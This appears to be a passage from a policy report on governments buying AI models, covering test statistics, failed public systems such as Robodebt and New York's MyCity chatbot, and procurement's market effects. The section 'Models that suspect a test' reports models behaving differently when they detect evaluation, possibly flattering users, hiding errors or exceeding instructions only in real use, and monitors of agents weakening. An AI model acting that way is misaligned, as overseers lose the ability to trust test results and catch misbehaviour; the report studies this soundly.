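The rule of three also works only if the test questions resemble the real ones. If the office writes easy questions, a test with no failures is little evidence that the model can handle hard ones. The rule is even less useful against attackers, because they don't choose their questions at random. They can keep rephrasing a request until something works, and then use the same trick every time.

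Checking real answers avoids some of these problems. An office that checked 300 random answers a month would have 3,600 after a year, and if none were wrong, the upper bound on the error rate would fall below 0.1%. But the count applies only to one version of the model. If the vendor replaced it in June, the answers from January to May would provide little evidence about the new version. A buyer whose model is updated often may therefore never collect enough evidence to rule out a rare failure.

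### Models that suspect a test

The arithmetic also depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Recent models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested, and this can affect what they do.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models act differently because they think they are being tested. Its investigators run automated audits, use tools that read a model's internal state, and have a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026). The post criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how much the awareness changed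 the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, a buyer can't tell how far to discount a good result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its assessment, that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a model always stays within its instructions when it recognizes that it is being tested, but not always in real work. The office could run 30,000 tests without a failure, and the 0.01% upper bound on the failure rate would apply only to tests.

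This probably matters less for the benefits chatbot than it sounds. A model that gets a deadline wrong by mistake will usually do so whether or not it detects a test. The danger is greater for behavior that a model could adjust, such as flattering the user, hiding an error or exceeding its instructions. A benefits office also has an advantage over the developer because it can send real questions through the same screen that claimants use, and these tests would look much like ordinary work. The model or the vendor could more easily recognize a burst of several thousand prompts from a government test account.

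Agents are getting harder to monitor in real use, which is where an agency should be able to catch a model that behaves well only in tests. An agent may take hundreds of steps to update a set of case files, too many for a supervisor to read, so operators often have a second model watch its actions and the reasoning it writes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. An agency can still read the letters a chatbot drafts, but if it lets an agent change records by itself, it would depend on monitoring that even specialists are finding less reliable.

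### Can buyers rely on other people's tests?

A buyer could reasonably reply that it shouldn't have to do all this. It isn't a county office's job to check whether a model could help make a biological weapon. The office can read the developer's documents, use tests that specialists have published, and assume that millions of other customers would have noticed any serious problem.

For some dangers, relying on what the developer publishes is clearly the best approach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers weapons, cyberattacks, research ability, user wellbeing and bias, and refers to outside testing by the research group METR. No civilian agency could repeat all that for every purchase. The card is also more than advertising, because it includes findings that reflect badly on the models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from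 misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", and it describes the results of its standard safety tests as mixed compared with those of the previous model.

The documents are weaker evidence about the product that employees use. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is the one for general use, but the card reports the standard safety tests for Mythos, and Fable's additional safeguards also block some harmless requests. The agency or its integrator then adds its own instructions and documents. The more they add, the less an agency can infer about the finished system from the developer's scores. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms did, and a system card doesn't cover that service.

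Developers also decide what to put in their documents, within OMB's loose requirements for language models. Hickok notes that xAI's card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias, while an updated card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias". A buyer comparing the two might think xAI had solved the problem or had stopped reporting it.

Shared tests from a public body avoid part of the conflict of interest. AISI has been releasing some of the software behind its own evaluations, and in June 2026 it published RealityTest, which checks whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when asked. The test is based on how real users ask the question and covers five languages in both text and speech. A city with an automated phone line could use it with few changes. But vendors can prepare for a published test, and national institutes won't write questions about one city's parking permits. Buyers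 still have to write those questions themselves, although agencies that administer the same rules could share them.

Agencies can learn about common faults from other customers' experience. If a new version of ChatGPT began to produce gibberish, businesses would complain within hours and OpenAI would fix it for everyone. But agencies will learn little from other customers about rare faults or faults specific to government work. A bank's employees, for example, won't notice that a model gets disability payments wrong.

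Agencies are the customers most likely to notice such a fault, but they have no good way to warn each other. Complaints usually go only to the vendor, so employees in one department may not learn that another has already found the same problem. Hickok's organization wants a public reporting system instead.

OMB wants agencies to use an online repository, which GSA is to develop, to share what they learn when they buy AI. But officials at GSA, VA and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security told GAO they weren't ready to contribute, because their policies didn't require them to collect such lessons. All four agreed to change those policies when GAO recommended it in April 2026. If they do, the next agency that orders a planning tool under an existing contract could learn from FEMA to check first whether the contract allows testing.

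## Why do failing government systems stay in use?

Governments in Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom have kept computer systems running long after clear warnings of serious errors. Inquiries, audits and court cases later established who had known about the errors and what finally stopped the systems.

Of the five cases below, only New York City's MyCity chatbot used a language model. The others used simple rules, risk scores or ordinary accounting software, and governments built some of them in-house. The cases show how slowly a public buyer can correct a bad system, but they are not evidence that AI models misbehave. They are also famous because they went so badly, so they can't show how often governments fail this way.

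### What went wrong

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. By law, entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for six months, averaging would give A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The person would then appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

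Government lawyers pointed this out in late 2014, before the scheme began, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The department ran pilots in 2015 and was sending 20,000 notices a week by late 2016. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after two people took it to the Federal Court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion.

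The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that scored their risk. Between 2004 and 2019, the office stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes (Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)). One couple's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as fines mounted, and their two daughters went into care (Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024)). That article puts the number of children whom courts removed from affected families at 3,104, while the first puts it at just over 1,600. The national ombudsman criticized the tax office's treatment of one group of parents in August 2017, and lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pressing the government until it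 gave way.

Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself from October 2013 to August 2015. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been added automatically (Bridge Michigan, 2024). The often-quoted error rate of 93% applies to findings that no human reviewed. By early 2017, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and was still checking others (InsuranceNewsNet, *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*). A federal lawsuit and pressure from the federal government seem to have ended the automatic findings, according to *Automating Public Services*, a study of canceled government systems (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022).

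The UK's state-owned Post Office has used the Horizon accounting system in its branches since 1999. Bugs made Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them. The chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry is satisfied that some employees of both the Post Office and Fujitsu, the supplier, knew that Horizon could show false gains and losses. The trade press published sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009, but the Post Office defended the system until it lost in the High Court in 2019.

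New York City launched its chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, journalists found that it told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). A year later, the city expanded it to cover government services in general. A new mayor took it down in early 2026.

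| System | Start | Early documented warning | End or latest status | People affected | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Pilots in 2015 | Late 2014, government lawyers | Stopped in November 2019 | About 381,000 received refunds | No overall figure, but averaging alone could not prove a debt |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2004 | August 2017, national ombudsman | 2019 | Tens of thousands of parents | No overall figure |
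| MiDAS | October 2013 | 2015, lawsuits | Automatic findings ended in August 2015, but the software stayed | About 40,000 accused | 93% of findings that no human reviewed |
| Horizon | 1999 | 2009, trade press | A later version was in use in July 2025 | 9,100 had received compensation by late 2025 | No overall figure |
| MyCity chatbot | September 2023 | March 2024, journalists | Offline by February 4, 2026 | Unknown, but it received over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 | 7% to 15% of questions in August 2025 |

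People inside these organizations may well have known of problems before the dates in the table.

New York City claimed that its chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) objected that the city had calculated this figure by dividing by the number of responses it had recorded. Dividing by the number of questions people asked gave an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7%.

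The city and the auditors also disagreed about user ratings. The auditors calculated that 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August 2025, or 71%, gave it a thumbs down. The city preferred to count negative ratings as a share of all questions, which gave about 2%, but that treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure would be too high if annoyed users were more likely to leave a rating.

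### Why the agencies kept going

A private customer who keeps getting wrong bills can usually go elsewhere. Robodebt's targets had no other welfare agency to turn to, and even giving up benefits did not free them, because the department pursued former recipients for debts from years earlier. It sent debt collectors after those who did not respond and could take their tax refunds. The department had chosen the system, and the errors did it little harm at first.

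Robodebt's errors even seemed to help the government's budget. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package that consisted mostly of Robodebt, and a false debt counted towards that target if the person paid it. Because mistakes brought in money, a more accurate system would have looked worse in the accounts even if it had been free. In the earlier switching calculation, Robodebt's *b*, the yearly cost of bad behavior, would have been negative on paper.

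Most of these gains never materialized. Robodebt was supposed to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, AAP reports.

Michigan's agency was also short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). An agency with that much debt had little reason to question a system that found so much fraud, though this doesn't prove that anyone wanted false accusations.

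The Australian department also avoided learning from complaints by settling them one at a time. Several members of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department disagreed, but it did not refer the rulings for a possible appeal. It corrected the debts of the people who had complained and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients could not easily use them.

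Even the official who ran the department's internal reviews had never read an important 2017 ruling, as she admitted to the royal commission (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Each correction was fair to the recipient, but it also took away their reason to keep challenging the system.

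New York's first response to its chatbot's errors was somewhat similar. The city improved some of the answers that journalists had exposed and seemed to limit the questions the chatbot would take. When auditors later asked the chatbot how to dispose of business trash, it replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. They also found that writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the answer. Fixing individual answers does little to correct this inconsistency, and the city would have needed repeated tests to find it. The city told the auditors that it already ran such tests, but supplied only a one-page summary of one from 2023.

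Admitting a failure can also damage politicians more than leaving the system in place. In January 2017, after many press stories about false debts, Australian ministers attacked the critics. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme, officials misled him about the legal advice. He concluded in his April report that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited the report against everyone who said otherwise.

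In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The commission cleared four other people. It did not refer either official for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

New York shows the same incentive without the deception. Mayor Eric Adams had promoted the chatbot, and when it failed he promised "the best chatbot system on the globe". His successor, Zohran Mamdani, had no such stake. He called it "functionally unusable" in his first month and cited it as an example of Adams's waste, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

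### What the suppliers lost

The Australian department and the Dutch tax office ran their own schemes, so two of the five systems had no outside supplier to punish. Australia did hire the consultancy PwC to help fix Robodebt. PwC prepared a critical report, but the department never took delivery of it.

Michigan kept its MiDAS software and its supplier even though the state had just been through one of the best-known software scandals in American government. According to an audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential, MiDAS rules were still helping to close fraud investigations between 2020 and 2022. Their continued use is less alarming because a 2017 state law requires people to make the fraud decisions.

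Fujitsu has suffered more, though very late. It has apologized, and said in July 2025 that it was talking to the government about contributing to the compensation (Fujitsu, 2025). The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* says more than £1.2 billion has gone to victims. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that Fujitsu is losing government business because of public anger, and that private companies worried about their reputations are avoiding it. Yet letters listed in the UK Parliament's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) show that in January 2026 Fujitsu was still answering questions about extensions to its government contracts and a new contract it had won. Switching costs probably help explain why the Post Office has stayed with Horizon for so long.

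In New York, the chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, and the city worked on it with a company called Nuvalence. Neither the audit nor the press reports mention a penalty for either company. The auditors found that the city had paid another contractor $2.5 million to plan the wider MyCity website and could not show that it had received the detailed plans. The city replied that it had held its vendors accountable.

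Contracts can protect a supplier even when the buyer wants to act. In Indiana, for example, an automated system for welfare applications wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps, health coverage and other benefits. Redden and colleagues report that the supplier expected the state to keep to the contract even though the system did not work as promised. The state won damages only after a long and expensive court case.

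Many contracts also cap what a supplier can owe. GSA's AI clause limits what a contractor pays towards taking a system out of service to 25% of the order's value. On a $600,000 order, roughly what New York reportedly spent on its chatbot's foundations, the contractor would pay at most $150,000. Such a cap is reasonable for a small company that could not survive an unlimited claim, but it leaves the public to pay most of the cost of a large failure.

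### Governments also cancel many systems

Governments do sometimes stop using automated systems. The best evidence comes from Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, who found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, canceled or banned.

| When it stopped | Systems |
|---|---|
| During investigation or development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
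| After the system was in use | 31 |
| Ban or moratorium, often before any use | 18 |

The government's own doubts about effectiveness contributed to the decision to stop a system in 31 cases, more than critical media coverage (24) or legal action (19) did. Many cases had several causes.

Some governments were careful and dropped their systems. The German state of Baden-Württemberg spent four years testing software that predicts burglaries, paid for an independent review and decided not to continue. A county in California dropped a tool that scored families' risk of child abuse because it could not see how the score was calculated. Boston withdrew new school bus schedules produced by an algorithm after parents protested. The US Department of Veterans Affairs also abandoned a suicide detection tool.

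As in well-functioning markets, either the agency in these cases did not yet depend on the system, or the people affected noticed the problem at once and could put pressure on the agency. Boston's parents knew immediately that a new pickup time would not work for them. By contrast, a Robodebt recipient often received no explanation of how the department had calculated the debt, and might have needed payslips from five years earlier to disprove it.

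Outside pressure mattered more once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems that governments canceled at that stage, 17 had drawn investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. The five scandals fit this pattern fairly well.

The study can't show what share of failing systems governments cancel, because it did not count the ones they kept. The researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching public documents, so they may also have missed many cancellations. An official who drops a poor tool after a two-week trial rarely announces it. Many of the bans concerned facial recognition, which some cities rejected on principle and may never have used.

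### Do private companies stop sooner?

Private companies can also be slow to correct faulty systems. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, disclosed in 2018 that a calculation error in its software had wrongly denied hundreds of struggling borrowers a change to their loans. The error lasted about eight years, and the bank foreclosed on more than 500 of those borrowers' homes.

A borrower in trouble can't easily move to another bank, and wouldn't know that a software error caused the refusal. Wells Fargo's case therefore looks more like Robodebt than like a canceled subscription. A harmed person's ability to see the error and leave seems to matter more than whether the system's owner is public or private. Many people dealing with welfare, tax and policing can do neither, so governments have this problem more often than a typical software company does.

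The comparison is less worrying for some of the AI that agencies now buy. When a chatbot drafts emails for civil servants, they see many of its mistakes themselves and can complain or stop using it. The five cases are a better guide to systems that judge or advise the public. A language model could make the problem worse in those systems because its errors are harder to reproduce. Robodebt took years to stop even though anyone with a calculator could have checked its averaging.

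### Courts, auditors, journalists and elections

When users can't leave a public body, democracies have other ways to correct it. In the five cases, these usually worked eventually, but most were slow.

Journalists were the fastest to expose failures. They reported on the faults in New York's chatbot six months after its launch, and Australian newspapers were describing false debts within about three months of Robodebt's full rollout. But journalists had no power to shut the systems down, and the chatbot stayed online for another 22 months, while Robodebt continued averaging income for almost three more years.

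Courts could force a change. The Federal Court cases ended Robodebt's income averaging about three years after the full rollout, and most of that delay came before anyone had brought a suitable case. Compensation took much longer, with the court approving another A$475 million on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share it.

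Claimants sued the state of Michigan in 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). The state fought them until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive damages (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. Only about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS had accused were eligible for a share, according to the AI Incident Database.

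Auditors identified problems but did little to change how governments behaved. Michigan's state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)), but published this six months after the automatic findings had stopped. New York's auditors reported more than two years after the chatbot's launch, and the city disagreed with all seven of their recommendations. When the new mayor's team chose to close the chatbot, his spokesperson credited the press coverage. The Australian Ombudsman's report probably prolonged Robodebt by giving ministers something to cite in its defense.

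Elections had the least predictable effect. New York's new mayor removed the chatbot about five weeks after taking office. Australia's change of government in 2022 led to the royal commission, but Robodebt had already ended. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee said the parents had suffered an "unparalleled wrong" (Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020)). The prime minister's party won the most seats in the election that March. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, so they can't easily use an election to object to a particular software system.

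In some respects these institutions do more than customers can. A customer who leaves a company gets no refund for its past mistakes and can't make it hand over internal emails. The royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents, and litigation led to refunds for people who had never complained.

But they are a weak substitute for customer pressure on a developer. A court rules on whether a system was lawful, so a vendor learns little from the ruling about whether a government should choose a model that invents 1% of its answers over one that invents 2%. The legal scholar Rashida Richardson, quoted by Redden and colleagues, notes that the outside vendor may never be held liable. None of the corrections in the five cases started with the government giving the work to a more reliable competitor. A developer watching these cases could reasonably conclude that the buyer would take most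 of the blame.

Governments could shorten the delay by making it easier for one complaint to help everyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including several of this kind listed in the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare rulings and that agencies bring them to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended letting independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions and giving a public body the power to audit them.

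A city could start by deciding, before it launches a chatbot, how many wrong answers would justify taking it offline and who would have the authority to do so. New York's chatbot was still officially a beta test when it closed, more than two years after its launch.

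## When has government buying made products safer for everyone?

In the 1980s, the US government's General Services Administration (GSA) helped bring airbags to ordinary cars by ordering a few thousand cars equipped with them. GSA now offers agencies ChatGPT and Claude. People who want governments to promote safety through AI purchases hope that one customer's requirements will again improve the product everyone buys. Governments have tried this with several technologies, and the failures are at least as clear as the successes.

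### Airbags, computers and accessible software

GSA asked for bids on 5,000 cars with driver airbags for the 1985 model year. General Motors opposed the specification. Only Ford bid, and it supplied its Tempo sedan. GSA worked with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which had legal authority to promote airbags to fleet owners, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). Ford also offered the system to commercial fleets (*Supplemental Driver Airbag System*), and several insurance companies bought it. GSA later ordered another 1,500 cars for $12 million, or $8,000 each (Los Angeles Times, *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*).

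The cars provided evidence that airbags worked on the road. By July 1987, the government's test fleets, which included police cars with retrofitted airbags, had driven more than 200 million miles. *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* reports that 103 of the 112 drivers in crashes that set off an airbag had minor injuries or none, but it does not compare them with drivers in similar crashes without airbags. NHTSA later counted 167 such crashes and knew of no airbag that had failed to deploy as designed. In 1988, Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six car lines (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988).

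A federal rule probably did more than GSA's purchase to spread airbags. In July 1984, the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to fit driver airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). The rule covered every new car, but it let carmakers choose belts, and the government's fleets gave them a reason to consider airbags. GSA's purchase had this effect even though it made up fewer than one in 2,000 of the roughly 11 million cars Americans bought in 1985.

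With computers, the government had far more buying power. In 1992, the Environmental Protection Agency started Energy Star Computers, a voluntary program in which manufacturers agreed to make more efficient machines and could put a logo on them (Johnson and Zoi's *Energy Star Computers* (1992)). To qualify, a computer had to drop to 30 watts or less when idle. In 1993, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy qualifying equipment. His order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), called the government "the largest purchaser of computer equipment in the world". It applied to personal computers, monitors and printers from October 1993, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*.

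Manufacturers could comply cheaply because they were already developing power-saving features for laptops. The label was older than the order, so some would have improved their machines anyway. President Bush tried the same method in 2001, when he told agencies to buy devices that used no more than one watt on standby (Route Fifty's *As promised, Bush orders less standby power use* (2001)).

Accessibility rules came closer to regulating software. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, requires federal agencies, with some exceptions, to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, such as word processors that work with screen readers. A company that makes its product accessible for the government will usually sell the same version to everyone, because maintaining two versions costs more. But vendors generally report on their own products' accessibility,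 and private employers and schools have duties under other disability laws, so it is hard to tell how much the purchasing rule achieved.

### Green buildings in California

In these cases, nobody can observe what the market would have done without the government. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) came closer by comparing cities. Some California cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme that awards points for features such as efficient energy and water use. Simcoe and Toffel examined whether private developers, who were not bound by these rules, registered more LEED buildings anyway.

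The researchers started with data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green policies tend to be richer and greener already, so the researchers matched 26 adopters with 180 similar cities that had no policy. They matched on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, their measure of environmental taste. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and other traits.

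Private developers registered 2.1 more LEED buildings for each year that a city had its policy, about 30% of the average total that the matched cities had reached by 2008. In neighboring cities with no policy of their own, the increase was 0.15 buildings a year, or 12% of their average. A city that favors green buildings might also speed up their permits, but it can't do that in neighboring cities, so its permitting can't explain the increase there.

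The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare each city before and after its policy. The estimate for adopting cities is still positive but no longer statistically significant, though the estimate for their neighbors is significant.

The policies seem to have worked by giving local architects and contractors a reason to learn the standard. Developers hesitated to build to it without professionals who knew it, and those professionals hesitated to learn it without customers. Cities that promised to build green created demand for their skills, and cities with policies gained more accredited professionals. Simcoe and Toffel found no sign that the policies worked mainly by making people aware of LEED, since the effect was no larger in greener cities.

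They also warn against applying the result too widely, because government is an unusually large customer for construction and landlords could charge 3% to 5% more rent for certified buildings. LEED registrations also don't measure how much energy the buildings saved.

### Two purchases that changed little

In 1989, the US government adopted GOSIP, a set of network protocols (the rules computers follow to exchange data) based on the international OSI standards. The government wanted equipment from different vendors to work together (NIST). From August 1990, agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought new networks or made major upgrades, according to *GOSIP Overview*.

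The market instead adopted TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet. *History of Computer Communications* describes a lack of OSI products and a bewildering choice of OSI protocols, while TCP/IP was already proven. Even COS, an industry body set up to promote OSI, chose TCP/IP for an internal network in 1987 because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI. The mandate also applied only to what agencies bought. Network administrators could buy the required products and keep running TCP/IP (history quoted in Purvy, 2022, *GOSIP & compliance*). The Commerce Department later proposed dropping the requirement (Tech Monitor).

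The Clipper chip failed within a few years, for a different reason. In 1993, the Clinton administration announced the chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls. The government would keep copies of the keys so it could listen in when it had legal authority. The administration hoped federal orders would help create a market, but private customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the government could decrypt, and foreign customers had even less. The algorithm was secret, so outsiders couldn't properly check it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the key system.

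### What separated success from failure

Five conditions explain most of the difference: a standard that buyers can measure, enough demand, a low cost of compliance, one product line for all customers, and some value to private customers. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Purchase | Measurable standard | Enough demand | Low cost | One product line | Private value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
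| Airbags | Yes | Enough for one production run | Moderate | Yes | Yes, protection in a crash |
| Energy Star | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, lower bills |
| Accessibility | Partly | Yes | Varies | Usually | Yes, for some users |
| Green buildings | Yes | Yes, locally | Moderate | No, but shared suppliers | Yes, higher rents |
| GOSIP | Yes, but with many options | Yes, on paper | No | No | Little |
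| Clipper | Yes | No | Moderate | No | Negative |

A large budget was neither necessary nor sufficient to change the wider market. GSA's airbag order was tiny, but it was big enough for one carmaker to fill, and other customers wanted airbags too. The GOSIP mandate covered the whole federal government, but the networking protocols it required lost to ones that already worked. The product's value to private buyers seems to matter most, because a government can't make them buy it by placing its own orders.

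### Do AI models meet the conditions?

Some safety properties would be fairly easy to measure. An agency can count how often a model invents benefit rules or how often a known jailbreak works, though this is harder than reading a power meter. Political neutrality has no agreed measure, so each buyer could interpret it differently. Very rare failures can be measured in principle, but that takes more tests than most agencies can afford.

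A pass mark gives vendors no reason to exceed it and could make some products worse. Simcoe and Toffel note that suppliers of green products may cluster just above a sharp threshold, including some that would otherwise have done better.

The cost of compliance varies widely. Publishing a fuller model card costs a developer almost nothing. Making a model more honest can take months of research, but this is a mostly fixed cost that the developer can spread over all its customers. The cost of airbags was harder to spread because Ford had to put a new one in every car.

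Developers often sell the same model to everyone, which makes changes made for a government buyer more likely to reach other customers. But they can give different customers different versions much more easily than a carmaker can. Anthropic offered defense and intelligence users a version called Claude Gov, with fewer usage restrictions and lighter monitoring, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The order mentions no change for other customers.

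Private buyers value some of the properties a government might select for more than others. A law firm wants a model that doesn't invent cases just as much as a ministry does, so honesty, like airbags, appeals to both kinds of buyer. Customers may also like a model that won't help a criminal, but they dislike one that refuses their own harmless requests, so a developer that trained its model to be more cautious for the government could lose sales elsewhere.

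The California result suggests that if agencies regularly paid for independent tests of the models they buy, more people would make a living testing models. Private companies could then hire the same testers, much as developers in neighboring cities could hire architects who had learned the LEED standard.

### How much business is at stake?

Anthropic's figures are unusually clear because its lawsuit over the government's ban put them in court filings. In March 2026, the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year (The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). Its total revenue was then running at about $19 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026)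 reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which comes to about $67 billion a year.

As a rough check, Anthropic's estimate of the savings under the October agreement with GSA implies that governments would pay $1.5 billion over about 27 months, or about $670 million a year.

| Estimate of public-sector revenue | Compared with total revenue of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, expected for 2026 | $19 billion a year (March) | 2.6% |
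| $500 million, expected for 2026 | $67 billion a year (third quarter) | 0.7% |
| $670 million a year, implied by the GSA discount | $67 billion a year (third quarter) | 1.0% |

The civilian share is even smaller. Anthropic tied more than $150 million of its recurring revenue to existing and expected Defense Department contracts, which would leave roughly $350 million, or 0.5% of the higher total. These estimates could be too low if government use has grown faster than the company expected in March, and they cover only one developer. Google and xAI presumably earn even less from federal chatbot subscriptions while charging agencies less than 50 cents.

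Total federal civilian spending on AI models is harder to estimate because agencies buy many of them as part of larger cloud and software contracts. Another indication of scale is that 3.5 million federal employees have access, equal to about 2% of the American workforce.

Government sales that make up around 1% of a developer's revenue can still pay for a good deal of safety work. If a developer kept half of $500 million in annual government sales as profit, it could rationally spend up to $250 million a year to keep that business. But if a requirement drove away customers who provide 1% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose $670 million in sales at the third-quarter rate, which is more than the public-sector business it expected in March. It would do better to build a separate government version or give up the sale.

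### Why officials have more influence than their budgets suggest

Anthropic feared the ban would cost it far more than the government had been paying it. Its chief financial officer told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least four times the public-sector revenue the company expected. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts. The Standard reported that the dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and that one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract.

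Anthropic made these claims while asking a court for help, so it had reason to stress the damage. Its revenue more than tripled between March and the third quarter, although this was after the court blocked the ban. Still, the individual contracts suggest that some private customers paid attention to how the government treated a vendor.

Security approvals may have a similar effect. In June 2025, Claude received FedRAMP authorization at the High level, one of the strictest US approvals for handling unclassified data in the cloud. A hospital or bank can treat such an approval as a sign that a product is secure, so the approval could be worth more to a vendor than the federal orders it allows.

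Vendors also want to stay on good terms with a government that can regulate them. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). When the government intervened over the company's Mythos and Fable models in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such actions had a "chilling effect" on research. Fortune added that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. A developer that hesitates might use the extra time to run safety tests or to find out what would please officials.

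Officials have mostly used this influence to punish or threaten a vendor, which is a poor way to reward gradual improvement. A bank hears about a presidential ban, but not that a rival scored two points higher for accuracy in a housing agency's competition. GSA could make good behavior more visible by publishing the accuracy and refusal scores of every model it offers. Private buyers, who spend far more than the government, could then use the scores too, and developers that did well could win more of their business.

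## Do rules for government purchases change the models everyone uses?

A government's requirement doesn't necessarily change the model a developer sells to everyone else. The developer can build a separate version for the government or, if that costs too much, give up the sale.

### What a vendor would choose

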